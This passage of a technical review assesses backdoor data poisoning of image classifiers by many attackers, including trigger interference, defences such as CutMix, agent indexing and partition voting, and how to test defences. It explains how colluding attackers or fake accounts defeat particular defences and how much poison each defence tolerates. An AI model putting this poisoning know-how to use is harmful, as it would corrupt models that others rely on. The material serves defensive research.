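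An experiment with five attackers, again with 0.5 per cent each, gave similar results. At a trigger density of 0.55, the attackers averaged 6.6 per cent with different labels and 93.7 per cent with a shared label. Sharing a label helped much less at a density of 0.15, where the average rose from 14.6 to 38.2 per cent. The sparse patterns had less in common. Datta and Shadbolt measured the cosine distance between triggers, which is 0 for patterns that point in the same direction and 1 for unrelated ones. It was about 0.88 at a density of 0.15 and 0.28 at 0.95.

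They also tried to make the triggers more distinct by transforming each pattern with a random orthogonal matrix. Even 100 attackers with a shared label then averaged only 23.8 per cent. This could be because the attackers no longer benefited from one another's poison, or because the transformation also made the triggers much fainter. The network recognised the true class of about 59 per cent of the pictures with these triggers, compared with about 10 per cent of those with the ordinary noise triggers. The experiment therefore does not show whether distinct triggers of normal strength would interfere with one another.

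### The claimed limit of one over the number of classes

Datta and Shadbolt have a different explanation. They argue that as the number of attackers grows without limit, the network's answer to any triggered picture becomes a random choice among all the classes. With |Y| classes, the ASR then tends to

1/|Y|

which is 10 per cent for CIFAR-10. Their proof sketch divides each picture into its ordinary content and the trigger, and assumes that the loss divides in the same way. With enough attackers, they say, the triggers amount to random noise. The updates that the triggers cause during training must then be random too, and so must the trained network's predictions.

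The division of the loss assumes a linear model, and the networks in the experiments are not linear. The inference from random triggers to random predictions is a bigger problem, because each attacker draws a pattern at random but then uses it with the same label throughout training. A network can learn that rule however the attacker chose the pattern.

The argument also does not require the attackers to choose different labels, so it should apply when all 100 choose the same one. Yet in that case the attack almost always succeeds. When the attackers were split evenly among five labels, the average success rate was close to one in five, although CIFAR-10 has ten classes. The limit is better stated as one over the number of equally popular target labels, and even that assumes that the network cannot tell the triggers apart.

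Random guessing would also give all the attackers similar results. In the first experiment with 100 attackers, each had about 96 test pictures, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points. The observed standard deviation was 14.0, so some attackers did much better than others. Several individual attackers in the smaller experiments scored below 1 per cent, although Datta and Shadbolt call 10 per cent a lower bound.

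A score near 10 per cent is ambiguous because they counted pictures that already belonged to the target class, which a network with no backdoor would also get right. They suggest subtracting 10 points to get a more meaningful figure.

According to a second theorem in the same paper, the effect occurs because a network has the capacity for only a limited number of backdoors. The paper's experiments do not support this. With as few as five attackers, the average ASR was below 40 per cent in every network tested, from one with 15,722 parameters to one with nearly 129 million. The paper concludes that backfiring does not depend on capacity. It also cites a study in which a backdoor took up 0.05 per cent of a network, and at that size 100 backdoors would need only 5 per cent.

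### Shared targets and escalation

The 2021 results are less consistent. On CIFAR-10, two attackers with the same target averaged 52.5 per cent, and two with different targets averaged 37.6 per cent. With four attackers, the averages were 48.5 and 19.7 per cent. Datta and colleagues explain backfiring as triggers competing to be the feature that marks the target class. This explanation implies that attackers with the same target should harm each other more, but they did better than attackers with different targets.

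The size of the difference is unreliable. Four attackers who all aimed for "bird" averaged 48.5 per cent in this experiment but 13.1 per cent in another in the same paper, apparently with the same settings. The triggers differ from run to run, and each experiment seems to have been run only once.

Datta and colleagues then let five attackers, all with the target label "bird", raise their poison rates. At the starting rate of 0.2, their ASRs ranged from 3.3 to 18.3 per cent. When one attacker doubled its rate to 0.4, its ASR rose from 10.0 to 53.3 per cent, and the other four averaged 3.7 per cent. When all five raised their rates to 0.9, none exceeded 8.3 per cent, a result that Datta and colleagues compare to mutually assured destruction.

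Dilution cannot explain the last result, because each attacker's share of the pool rose from 2.4 to 10.8 per cent. The trigger in this paper also grows with the poison rate. If the rate p scales the height and width of the trigger's region as well as the density within it, the trigger covers about p³ of the picture. That is 8 pixels at a rate of 0.2, 66 at 0.4 and 746 at 0.9. The attacker who doubled the rate would have had twice as many poisoned pictures and a trigger about eight times as large.

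The collapse at a rate of 0.9 also conflicts with the later paper, in which five attackers with a shared target and triggers covering 95 per cent of the picture averaged 98.4 per cent. In the 2021 experiment, more than half of the pool consisted of noisy pictures labelled "bird", so a network that learned to call noise "bird" would have satisfied all five attackers. Neither paper explains the discrepancy, so the idea that escalation makes every attacker fail needs independent confirmation.

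The later paper also separates the poison rate from the trigger's density. As more of 100 attackers raised their poison rates, from 0.15 to 0.55 and then to 0.95, individual results changed but the collective ASR did not. There is no sign that attackers gain by raising their rates together, though one attacker may gain by doing so alone.

### Triggers that coexist

Li, He and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*. They planted ten triggers of different kinds in CIFAR-10, including a single altered pixel, a checkerboard patch, faint stripes, a colour filter and the WaNet warp. Each trigger had its own set of poisoned images. The table gives the ASR averaged over the ten triggers and four networks, two convolutional and two transformers.

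| Poisoned pictures per trigger | Share per trigger | Same target for all | Next class | Random targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 98.5% | 88.0% | 86.4% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 82.9% | 38.4% | 65.7% |
| 25 | 0.05% | 64.0% | 15.4% | 41.2% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 33.3% | 3.0% | 23.3% |

In the "next class" version, every trigger moves a picture to the class after its true one in the dataset's numbering, so a deer becomes a dog. The network has to recognise both the trigger and the picture's true class, which is probably why this version needs the most poison. In the random-target version, each trigger presumably had one randomly chosen label. The paper's formula could also mean a different random label for each picture, but no attack could reach 86 per cent that way.

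With 500 pictures each, ten triggers worked in the same network, and clean accuracy stayed at 95 to 96 per cent. Success rates fall further down the table because the network has fewer pictures from which to learn each trigger, so the fall is not evidence of interference. Some triggers work with far fewer pictures than others. With ten pictures each and a shared target, the Dynamic trigger, which a generator computes separately for each picture, succeeded 90.3 per cent of the time, while a smooth low-contrast pattern succeeded 1.8 per cent.

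The main results do not include runs with each trigger on its own at the same count, so they cannot rule out mild interference, but they do contain one clear case of it. With random targets and 500 pictures each, eight of the triggers had ASRs above 88 per cent, while the checkerboard reached only 51.6 per cent and Adv, an adversarially altered version of the same checkerboard, only 41.8 per cent. Both had been close to 100 per cent with a shared target. With random targets, their two rates add up to 93 per cent at 500 pictures each and 92 per cent at 50, roughly what one would expect if the network could not tell the two triggers apart and divided its answers between their labels.

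Li and colleagues suggest that other triggers easily disturb fixed patterns. A more specific explanation is that the two checkerboards are similar, which also fits Datta and Shadbolt's noise triggers.

Results on 20 classes of ImageNet were weaker. When attackers shared a target and together poisoned 1 per cent of the data, three whole-image triggers had average success rates between 53 and 65 per cent, and two patches averaged below 8 per cent. When the attackers poisoned 10 per cent of the data, most of the triggers again worked well together.

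### Overwriting and cross-activation

Attacks may also happen one after another, for example when somebody downloads a backdoored model and fine-tunes it on newly poisoned data. Li and colleagues simulated this by adding a new trigger every ten epochs. Later triggers could overwrite earlier ones. The single-pixel trigger's attack success rate fell from 91.9 per cent to 41.0 per cent after they added the checkerboard trigger, and to 2.5 per cent after they added the next one.

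According to the paper's description of the method, the earlier poison stays in the training set when the next attacker adds more. If so, later stages should resemble the simultaneous attack, in which the single-pixel trigger kept an ASR of 94 per cent. The collapse would be easier to explain if the network trained mainly on each new trigger and forgot the previous ones, much as later clean training weakened some of the language-model backdoors described earlier.

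Other triggers recovered. The checkerboard's ASR had fallen to 45 per cent before the Dynamic trigger was added, then returned to 100 per cent. Li and colleagues call this cross-activation and suggest it happens because the two patterns have similar pixels. The Dynamic and Trojan triggers, which attackers compute by optimisation, activated each other's backdoors in 79 and 94 per cent of cases.

Cross-activation between similar triggers helps attackers who want the same output, because each benefits from the others' poisoned data. If the attackers want different outputs, the similarity makes their triggers ambiguous.

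A single attacker can exploit this by blending several triggers into every poisoned picture. Li and colleagues combined four and got an ASR above 90 per cent. Some of the triggers also worked alone. The colour filter's ASR fell from 96.7 per cent early in training to 52.9 per cent at the end, and WaNet's fell from 45.8 to 21.4 per cent.

### Explaining the disagreement

Datta and colleagues tested ten attackers who each poisoned 1.2 per cent of the data, and the ASR averaged 12.7 per cent. Li and colleagues tested ten triggers, each in 1 per cent of the data, and the ASR averaged at least 86 per cent under all three labelling schemes. The total amount of poison was also similar, at 12 and 10 per cent, so something other than dilution must explain the difference.

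The most likely explanation for the different results is the kinds of trigger used. Datta and colleagues gave every attacker a pattern of random pixels, which a network may treat as variants of one texture. Li and colleagues used ten clearly different kinds of trigger, and only the most closely related pair interfered with each other.

Differences in training may also explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues trained their convolutional networks for 60 epochs with a starting learning rate of 0.1. Datta and Shadbolt used a rate of 0.001 and stopped after about 30 epochs, and clean accuracy in their comparison of 1 and 100 attackers was around 85 per cent. A network that has not learned the ordinary classes well may also fail to learn small differences between noise patterns. Training a network on ten noise triggers with the settings that let ten different triggers coexist would show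 how much of the disagreement comes from training, but neither group did this.

Backdoors can also coexist in language models. Bouger and colleagues planted eight in one model, and all eight coexisted. Triggers made of different words are easy for a model to distinguish, even when they have the same form. But a single team planted all eight, so the experiment did not test how rival attackers' backdoors would affect one another.

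### When a defender can count on interference

Datta and Shadbolt conclude that models may not need significant defences against backdoors if several attackers are likely. This advice is risky because a defender rarely knows how many attackers there are, and a lone attacker in their experiments succeeded about 90 per cent of the time. Several attackers interfere with one another only if the network treats their triggers as similar and the attackers want different outputs.

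Many attackers will want the same output without coordinating. Everyone who poisons a spam filter to get messages through wants the label "not spam", so similar triggers would help them all. One person can also pose as many contributors and give every account the same trigger and target. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider attackers who collude or register under several identities.

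Even when backdoors interfere with one another, the network still misclassifies many triggered pictures. In the heat maps, when ten attackers poisoned their whole contributions with triggers covering 10 per cent of the picture, the network identified the true class of only 40.3 per cent of triggered pictures. At a density of 0.8, it identified 13.5 per cent. A clean network would also make some of these errors, because the noise hides the picture, but the heat maps include no clean network for comparison. An attacker who wants a stop sign misread as anything else may still succeed even when the backdoor fails.

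## Defending when attackers are numerous

A defender can't count on attackers to spoil one another's backdoors, so a dataset with many contributors still needs a defence. Researchers designed most defences for a single attacker. With many attackers, there are more triggers to neutralise, and a few attackers can succeed even when the average ASR is low.

### CutMix against a growing number of attackers

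Datta and colleagues applied CutMix to their pooled dataset. CutMix pastes a box from one picture into another and mixes their labels. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Attackers, N | Average ASR, no defence | Average ASR, CutMix | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 45.8 ± 9.0% | 92.6% | 84.5% |
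| 2 | 45.4 ± 3.0% | 30.6 ± 12.9% | 89.4% | 85.2% |
| 5 | 22.3 ± 1.4% | 17.8 ± 12.8% | 88.6% | 82.0% |
| 10 | 12.7 ± 1.5% | 14.3 ± 13.0% | 79.2% | 78.9% |
| 100 | 9.3 ± 1.3% | 7.8 ± 18.7% | 74.5% | 72.7% |

CutMix halved the ASR with one attacker and cut the average ASR by a third with two. With five or more, each change is smaller than its standard error (about 4 points for ten attackers), so it is unclear whether CutMix helped or harmed. It also lowered clean accuracy by up to eight points, whereas Borgnia and colleagues found almost no loss.

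On handwritten digits, CutMix lowered the average ASR at every number of attackers: from 96.3 to 55.6 per cent with one, from 15.5 to 9.2 with five, from 8.6 to 3.2 with ten and from 5.1 to 3.0 with 100. The deviations were all below 3 points. Clean accuracy fell from 96.1 to 85.3 per cent with one attacker but rose from 72.2 to 80.2 per cent with ten.

Neither their results table nor their appendix includes a figure for adversarial training, so the dilution argument remains untested against many attackers too.

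### What an average can hide

With 100 attackers, CutMix left an average ASR of 7.8 per cent, which sounds harmless, but the standard deviation was 18.7 points. Those two numbers would fit 5 attackers who succeed 89 per cent of the time and 95 who succeed 3.5 per cent of the time. They would equally fit 10 attackers at 64 per cent and 90 at 1.6 per cent. These are only two of many possible distributions, but all of them include at least one fairly successful attacker. Because no ASR can be negative, an average μ and a standard deviation σ imply that

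highest ASR ≥ μ + σ²/μ

which here is about 53 per cent. Without a defence, the average was 9.3 per cent and the deviation 1.3 points, so no attacker could have exceeded about 23 per cent. CutMix may have lowered the average slightly while making the best attacker much more successful.

This comparison assumes that the deviations measure differences between attackers, as Datta and colleagues state, but there are two reasons to doubt this. With only one attacker there are no such differences, yet CutMix has a deviation of 9.0 points at N = 1. With 100 attackers, each probably had fewer than 100 test pictures, so chance alone should have produced a deviation of about 3 points in the undefended network. Some of the deviations may instead measure variation between repeated runs.

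*Low-Loss Subspace Compression* provides a clearer case. Datta and Shadbolt tested an ensemble of independently trained networks against ten attackers and found an average ASR of 10 per cent, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The formula gives a highest ASR of 100 per cent, and the figures fit only if one attacker always succeeded and the other nine never did. The results with two and five attackers follow the same pattern.

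### Defences designed for one attacker

In *Backdoors Stuck At The Frontdoor*, Datta and Shadbolt compared four defences against 1 and 100 attackers. Two of them change the training data. One is CutMix, and the other is backdoor adversarial training, their adaptation of the made-up patches of Geiping and colleagues, in which the defender puts 20 random triggers on half of its own pictures and keeps the true labels. The other two are filters:

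- Spectral signatures finds the direction in which a network's internal features vary most within each labelled class, then removes the pictures that lie furthest along it.
- Activation clustering splits each class into two groups by their internal features and removes a group that looks poisoned.

They made the test easy for the defender by letting it supply 80 per cent of the data. Even so, they report that the defences became less effective as the number of attackers grew, and that some defences raised the average ASR. The spectral filter could do little even against one attacker, because its settings let it remove at most 5 of the attacker's 66 poisoned pictures.

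Backdoor adversarial training was the weakest of the four. Datta and Shadbolt also tested it against five attackers whose random triggers covered 55 per cent of the picture.

| Target labels of the five attackers | Average ASR, no defence | Average ASR, with defence | Highest ASR, no defence | Highest ASR, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All different | 6.6% | 15.4% | 14.6% | 47.5% |
| Two the same | 20.5% | 18.1% | 62.2% | 38.4% |
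| All the same | 93.7% | 27.4% | 97.6% | 51.7% |

The defence worked well against attackers who shared a target, but it more than doubled the average ASR of attackers with different targets. A likely reason is that the extra noisy pictures taught the network to distinguish noise patterns it had confused, which would have reduced the interference between attackers. These seem to be single runs, so the rise could also be due to chance. Datta and Shadbolt say that using a defence is the defender's dominant strategy, meaning that it is better whatever the attackers do, but the first row contradicts this.

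### Triggered pictures that lose their true label

A network can still misclassify triggered pictures when the attacks fail, and a defence may not fix this. With 100 attackers and no defence, Datta and Shadbolt found that the network correctly classified only 10 to 16 per cent of triggered pictures on four datasets. Backdoor adversarial training hardly changed accuracy on triggered pictures in the five-attacker test, where it was 13 to 14 per cent with the defence and 11 to 13 per cent without it.

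Their later paper measures both outcomes on CIFAR-10 for a wider range of defences, with triggers that cover 40 per cent of the image. The last three rows list defences designed for many attackers.

| Defence | ASR, N = 2 | ASR, N = 5 | ASR, N = 10 | True class, N = 2 | True class, N = 5 | True class, N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 28.5% | 21.0% | 12.5% | 13.5% | 11.5% |
| CutMix | 12.8% | 11.0% | 10.1% | 4.65% | 52.6% | 44.0% |
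| Backdoor adversarial training | 10.0% | 7.7% | 9.9% | 37.5% | 41.5% | 8.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.7% | 9.3% | 10.6% | 10.9% |
| Activation clustering | 10.7% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 43.0% | 45.0% | 44.8% |
| Agent augmentation | 6.0% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 24.5% | 36.5% | 34.9% |
| Agent indexing | 5.5% | 9.0% | 10.4% | 32.0% | 49.5% | 55.8% |
| Agent subspace | 5.1% | 3.4% | 10.1% | 48.5% | 55.0% | 62.9% |

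(The 4.65 per cent for CutMix is probably a misprint for 46.5.)

A clean network would also score about 10 per cent on this measure of ASR, so most of the defences neutralise the average trigger. They differ more in the true-class columns. Leaving aside the probable misprint, CutMix and activation clustering restored the true labels in over 40 per cent of cases, although Datta and Shadbolt say that single-attacker defences cannot do this. Both defences did better than agent augmentation.

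The low ASR for spectral signatures is misleading. With ten attackers, the filter could have removed at most about a tenth of the poisoned pictures, so the training set was still heavily poisoned. The network may have given every triggered picture the same label, one that no attacker had chosen, which would explain the near-zero ASR and the true-class figure near 10 per cent.

The true-class figures are also questionable. In another test in the paper, the trigger replaced every pixel, so the network should have been guessing, with 10 per cent accuracy. Yet it identified the true class 46.1 per cent of the time with the agent subspace defence and 32.2 per cent with activation clustering. Either the triggers did not cover the whole picture or the measurement was wrong, so the ranking of the defences needs independent confirmation.

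### Simulating many attackers

In agent augmentation, the defender simulates many harmless attackers by adding noise patterns to its own pictures and keeping the correct labels. Datta and colleagues left 40 per cent of the defender's pictures clean and divided the other 60 per cent equally among the simulated attackers, each with its own pattern.

In agent indexing, the defender trains a separate model for each contributor, leaving out that contributor's data. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for both defences.

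| Attackers, N | Average ASR, agent augmentation | Clean accuracy | Average ASR, agent indexing | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 78.9% | 4.5% | 87.6% |
| 2 | 7.7% | 77.4% | 7.4% | 86.5% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 78.5% | 3.7% | 89.4% |
| 10 | 5.2% | 76.2% | 2.1% | 85.3% |
| 100 | 3.1% | 71.0% | 2.2% | 82.1% |

Agent augmentation had its largest effect on a lone attacker, whose attack success rate (ASR) fell from 92.5 to 7.4 per cent. Datta and colleagues attribute this to the backfiring effect, but simulated attackers keep the true labels, so they do not compete to control the network's output as real attackers do. Lower label agreement is a simpler explanation.

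Suppose the pool has 50,000 pictures. The defender supplies 20,000 and adds noise to 12,000 of them, while the attacker poisons 6,000. If both sets are spread evenly over the ten classes, 1,200 noisy deer are labelled "deer" and 600 are labelled "truck". A network that cannot distinguish the noise patterns should then classify a noisy deer as "deer".

By this reasoning, the defender's stamped pictures must outnumber the poisoned pictures with any one target label. With V for the defender's share of the pool, p for the fraction of their data that attackers poison, and q for the fraction of the poison with the most popular target label, the condition is

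0.6V > (1 − V)pq

For a lone attacker, q is 1. With V = 0.4, as in the experiment, the defence should hold until the attacker poisons 40 per cent of their contribution. If the defender supplied a tenth of the pool, the limit would be about 7 per cent. This condition is a rough derivation. Datta and colleagues did not test it, since every attacker in their comparison of defences used a poison rate of 0.2. The condition also assumes the network confuses the triggers, so it would not apply to an attacker who uses a logo or a checkerboard.

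The loss in clean accuracy was almost 14 points with one attacker and 3.5 with 100. In Datta and colleagues' results, clean accuracy was between 1.7 and 7.8 points lower with agent augmentation than with CutMix. These results are evidence against their argument that agent augmentation preserves the useful features of each class better because CutMix moves them into pictures of other classes.

The later version simulated 200 attackers, while backdoor adversarial training used 20 patterns. The two defences had similar average attack success rates against five and ten attackers, so using more patterns did not clearly help.

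### Leaving out the contributor who asks

When a contributor submits a picture to a system that uses agent indexing, the system answers with the model that has never seen that contributor's data. With D_j for the data from contributor j, the training set for contributor i is

S_i = all D_j with j ≠ i

S_i does not contain the attacker's trigger unless someone else happens to use a similar one. If there is only one attacker, S_i contains only the defender's own clean images.

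Agent indexing had the lowest average ASR on CIFAR-10 and kept more clean accuracy than agent augmentation. With 100 attackers, its accuracy was 82.1 per cent, compared with 74.5 per cent for the undefended network. The higher accuracy is hard to explain, because each model trains on 99.4 per cent of the same pool. Datta and colleagues suggest that accuracy holds up because contributors' pictures are similar enough to replace whatever the defender leaves out. If one hospital supplied all the examples of a rare disease, however, no other contributor could replace them, and the hospital's own doctors would get answers from the one model trained without any.

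The defence needs one model for each contributor. It also requires a way to identify who supplied each input, which is possible for a service with accounts but not for a car that photographs a stop sign. An attacker can get around it by submitting the triggered picture through somebody else's account, since that person's model is trained on data that includes the attacker's.

Datta and colleagues outline a version for unknown users. The system estimates which contributor's data the new picture most resembles, then removes that data's influence by retraining, loading stored weights or adjusting the current ones. They tested only the case where the contributor's identity is known. Retraining for every query would be impractical, and an attacker could try to make a triggered picture resemble someone else's data.

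### Combining models in a subspace

Agent subspaces avoid the need to know who is asking. Datta and Shadbolt start one model per contributor from identical weights and train each on the data that leaves that contributor out. They also penalise the models for drifting apart:

loss of model i = error on S_i + (β/(N − 1)) · Σ over j ≠ i of dist(θ_i, θ_j)

Here θ_i is the weights of model i, and "dist" is the cosine distance between two sets of weights. β is 0.05. To classify a picture, the defender either averages the weights of all the models or combines the predictions of 1,000 random blends of the models. Both methods gave similar accuracy.

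The method depends on keeping the models close together. With ten attackers, it identified the true class of 62.9 per cent of triggered pictures. That share fell to 14.9 per cent when the models started from different random weights and to 14.7 per cent when the loss pushed them apart.

Datta and Shadbolt suggest that close models share the features common to all the datasets and lose those specific to one trigger. This is plausible with two attackers, because each trigger is missing from half of the models. With ten, each trigger is present in nine models out of ten, which makes it almost as common as any ordinary feature. If their explanation is right, the defence should weaken as the number of attackers grows, but the true-class figure rose. The average ASR also rose, from 3.4 per cent with five attackers to 10.1 per cent with ten, though that is still about what a clean network would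 score.

Training took 5,000 epochs, compared with about 30 for an ordinary network. With three contributors, that is roughly 500 times as much training.

### Voting over separate parts of the data

Wang and colleagues favour majority voting among models trained on separate parts of the data, an approach with a guarantee that holds for any number of attackers. If the defender assigns pictures to parts by a fixed rule, each picture an attacker adds can change at most one vote.

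Suppose the most popular answer has v₁ votes and the runner-up v₂. An attacker who corrupts m models can at worst move m votes from the first answer to the second, so the result is safe as long as v₁ − m > v₂ + m, or

m < (v₁ − v₂)/2

For example, if 50 models vote on a picture of a deer and 38 answer "deer" and 6 "truck", removing any 15 training pictures would not change the result. This holds for any trigger and however closely the attackers cooperate, because it depends only on the number of poisoned pictures. If the rule assigns pictures to parts by their content, altering an existing picture counts as two changes, since it may move the picture from one part to another.

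The guarantee holds only up to a small number of poisoned pictures, whatever their share of the training set. Even with unanimous votes, tolerating 500 added pictures would take more than 1,000 models, each trained on about 50 pictures. In practice, a single poisoned picture rarely corrupts a model, so the vote may stay correct with more poisoned pictures than the guarantee covers.

A defender who knows where the data came from can instead put all of each contributor's pictures in the same part. If 1,000 people supply 50 pictures each, the defender can sort the people into 50 groups of 20 and train a model on each group's pictures. By the same counting argument, the same vote of 38 to 6 then tolerates 15 malicious contributors, however many of their pictures they poison. Accuracy could suffer if contributors supply very different kinds of pictures.

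### Collusion and false identities

Any defence that counts contributors fails if one person can pose as several. Two accounts with the same trigger and target are enough to defeat agent indexing, as Datta and colleagues acknowledge. The model that leaves out the first account still trains on the poison from the second. In a pool with ten attackers, that poison would amount to 600 pictures, more than many backdoors need.

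The defender could train a separate model without each pair of contributors, but 100 contributors would require 4,950 models, and leaving out each group of three would require 161,700. Agent subspaces are also weak against a trigger shared by two accounts, because it appears in every model.

Voting by contributor degrades more gradually. In the example with 50 groups, an attacker would need accounts in at least 16 of them to exceed the guarantee. Drawing the groups at random after contributions close stops attackers from choosing which groups their accounts join. But 16 accounts are only 1.6 per cent of the contributors, so the guarantee gives little protection where accounts are free.

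Agent augmentation does not depend on identities, but attackers who agree on a target label concentrate their poison on it. In the test of backdoor adversarial training, which works similarly, five attackers with a shared target still averaged 27.4 per cent, compared with 15.4 per cent for attackers with different targets.

Data scraped from the web usually has no reliable contributor identities, which rules out agent indexing, subspaces and voting by contributor. Agent augmentation requires a large stock of trusted pictures, which someone who relies on scraping is unlikely to have. CutMix, activation clustering and voting over individual pictures remain possible.

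### When every attacker adds more poison

In the 2021 experiments, new attackers divided a fixed amount of poison among themselves. In an open dataset, each new attacker would normally bring more. If a clean set has 50,000 pictures and each of N attackers adds 500 poisoned ones, then

one attacker's share = 500/(50,000 + 500N)

total poison share = 500N/(50,000 + 500N)

| Attackers, N | Size of set | Poison count per attacker | Share per attacker | Total poison share |
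|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,500 | 500 | 0.99% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 55,000 | 500 | 0.91% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 500 | 0.50% | 50.0% |

With 100 attackers, each trigger is half as common as it would be with one attacker, but half of the training set is poisoned. Other attackers' poisoned pictures lower a trigger's share as much as clean pictures do, which is another reason not to treat dilution as protection.

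A defence that works against a fixed amount of poison can therefore fail as attackers join. In the agent augmentation example, the 12,000 stamped pictures would be outnumbered once more than 24 attackers with the same target had added 500 pictures each. A filter that removes a set number of pictures also misses more of the poison as the amount of poison grows. Limiting how much each account may contribute limits the poison from that account, but it limits the total only if the defender also controls who can open accounts.

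## Testing whether a baseline has worked

A defender can't measure the attack success rate (ASR) of an unknown trigger. To test a defence, they instead plant a backdoor with a known trigger in a copy of the training data, apply the defence and check whether the backdoor still works. This shows how well the defence works against similar attacks, but not whether the original data is clean.

### The procedure

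1. Fix the threat model. Decide how many examples the attacker can add or alter, whether they can change labels and whether they know the defence, then choose several kinds of trigger to match.
2. Record the poison count, poison share and label agreement, both before and after the defence transforms the data.
3. Train defended and undefended models on the poisoned copy, and do the same on a copy without the planted poison. Use the same settings throughout and repeat each run with at least five random seeds.
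4. Measure clean accuracy, ASR and the percentage of triggered inputs that still receive their true label.
5. Repeat the test with an attacker who knows the defence and tunes the attack against it.

Published tests are often narrower than this. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Over 73 per cent used CIFAR-10 or the MNIST digits, and only about 58 per cent considered an adaptive attacker. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) had already listed a lack of adaptive attacks and too few attack settings among common pitfalls.

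The true-label measurement is needed because a network can still misclassify triggered pictures when the backdoor fails, as the tests with many attackers showed. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this measurement robust accuracy in *BackdoorBench*, a widely used benchmark. They found that restoring the true label was much harder on datasets with many classes, although networks also make more ordinary errors on those datasets.

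### Measuring the cost without an attack

The models trained without planted poison show how much the defence harms performance when there is no attack. Without them, recovery from the attack can look like a general benefit of the defence, as with the accuracy that CutMix gained in Borgnia and colleagues' tests.

In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) measured this loss of accuracy for eight defences in BackdoorBench. They ran each defence on poisoned networks and on matching networks trained with only about ten poisoned pictures, too few to plant a backdoor. Over eleven seeds, plain fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of the nearly clean networks by 0.13 points, and I-BAU lowered it by 5.70. SAU lowered it by 2.70 points, although the usual comparison on poisoned networks showed a drop of only 1.39.

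They also found that a training setting had distorted published results. BackdoorBench normally lowers the learning rate gradually over 100 epochs, but its settings for three attacks delayed the first reduction until training was over. This left the poisoned networks undertrained, so repairing them appeared to improve accuracy. For WaNet, three repair methods raised the nearly clean networks' accuracy by an average of 1.84 points with the delayed schedule, but lowered it by 0.78 points with the normal one.

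The learning-rate schedule also affected whether the backdoor was removed. The same three repairs removed a patch backdoor in all 33 runs with the normal schedule but in only 15 of 33 without it. Anyone who changes the number of epochs between runs should therefore rescale the schedule to match.

### Separating dilution from other effects

To find out whether dilution explains a fall in ASR, the defender has to vary the number of poisoned examples, their share of the training set and the length of training separately. The table lists the runs for the 50,000-image example, with a batch size of 32.

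| Run | Size of set | Poison count | Poison share | Epochs | Updates | Triggered presentations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50,000 | 500 | 1% | 50 | 78,125 | 25,000 |
| Clean pictures added, same updates | 100,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 25 | 78,125 | 12,500 |
| Clean pictures added, same epochs | 100,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 50 | 156,250 | 25,000 |
| Half the poison | 50,000 | 250 | 0.5% | 50 | 78,125 | 12,500 |
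| Twice the data and poison | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 25 | 78,125 | 25,000 |
| Longer baseline | 50,000 | 500 | 1% | 100 | 156,250 | 50,000 |
| Augmented copy of every picture | 100,000 | 500 to 1,000 | 0.5% to 1% | 25 | 78,125 | 12,500 to 25,000 |

In the last row, the count depends on how many copies keep a working trigger. The added clean pictures should be new, unaugmented photographs with the same mix of classes. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so a defender who uses it can halve the set sizes and poison counts, starting with 25,000 pictures and adding the other 25,000.

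| Pattern of ASR | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Adding clean pictures changes little, but halving the poison lowers the ASR | The count matters, and more clean data will not protect the model |
| Adding clean pictures lowers the ASR in both versions, and doubling data and poison together leaves it unchanged | The share matters, and dilution works |
| Adding clean pictures lowers the ASR with the same updates but not with the same epochs | The shorter run had too few triggered presentations, and longer training may bring the backdoor back |
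| Augmented copies lower the ASR, but clean pictures do not | The augmentation has an effect of its own, beyond dilution |
| Augmented copies and clean pictures lower the ASR equally | Dilution may explain both, if the augmentation erased the trigger from the copies |
| Every run is near 100 per cent or near chance | The test is uninformative at this poison count |

The longer baseline shows whether extra updates strengthen the backdoor on their own. If they do, they could hide a dilution effect in the run with clean pictures and the same number of epochs.

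A dirty-label patch on 500 pictures often brings the attack success rate (ASR) close to 100 per cent, which is too high to show a difference. The defender should lower the poison count until the baseline's ASR is between 40 and 80 per cent, then scale the other rows to match.

Online crops and CutMix leave the set at 50,000 pictures, so their control should match the number of surviving triggers rather than add clean pictures. Random crops leave a whole patch on about 154 of the 500 poisoned pictures in each epoch. The defender can remove the patch from the other 346, keep their false labels and train without crops. If the ASR falls as far as it does with crops, the loss of whole patches is enough to explain the protection.

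### Chance levels, seeds and tuning

A defender can correct a published rate that includes test pictures from the target class. Let K be the number of classes, with equally many test pictures in each, and c the fraction of triggered target-class pictures that the network labels correctly. Then

rate over all test pictures = c/K + (1 − 1/K) · ASR

If c is 95 per cent, a reported rate of 14 per cent corresponds to an ASR of only 5 per cent.

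The chance level stays above zero even when the target class is excluded. A network with 94 per cent accuracy that spreads its errors evenly labels about 0.7 per cent of the other pictures "truck". At the 81.6 per cent accuracy of composite adversarial training, the figure is 2.0 per cent, so the method's average ASR of 2.44 per cent was close to chance. The best reference is the ASR of a model trained with the same defence but without the poison, because the trigger itself can cause errors by hiding part of the picture.

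Variation between seeds usually causes more error than the limited size of the test set. If the ASR varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean is about ±25 points with three seeds, ±12 with five and ±7 with eleven. Abad, Krček and colleagues repeated one patch attack ten times against each of several defences. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied widely for more than half.

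An average over runs can also hide a backdoor that takes hold in only some of them, so the defender should report the result for every seed. Even if the attack fails in all of five runs, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its chance of succeeding in another run is 45 per cent, and after eleven failures in eleven runs it is still 24 per cent.

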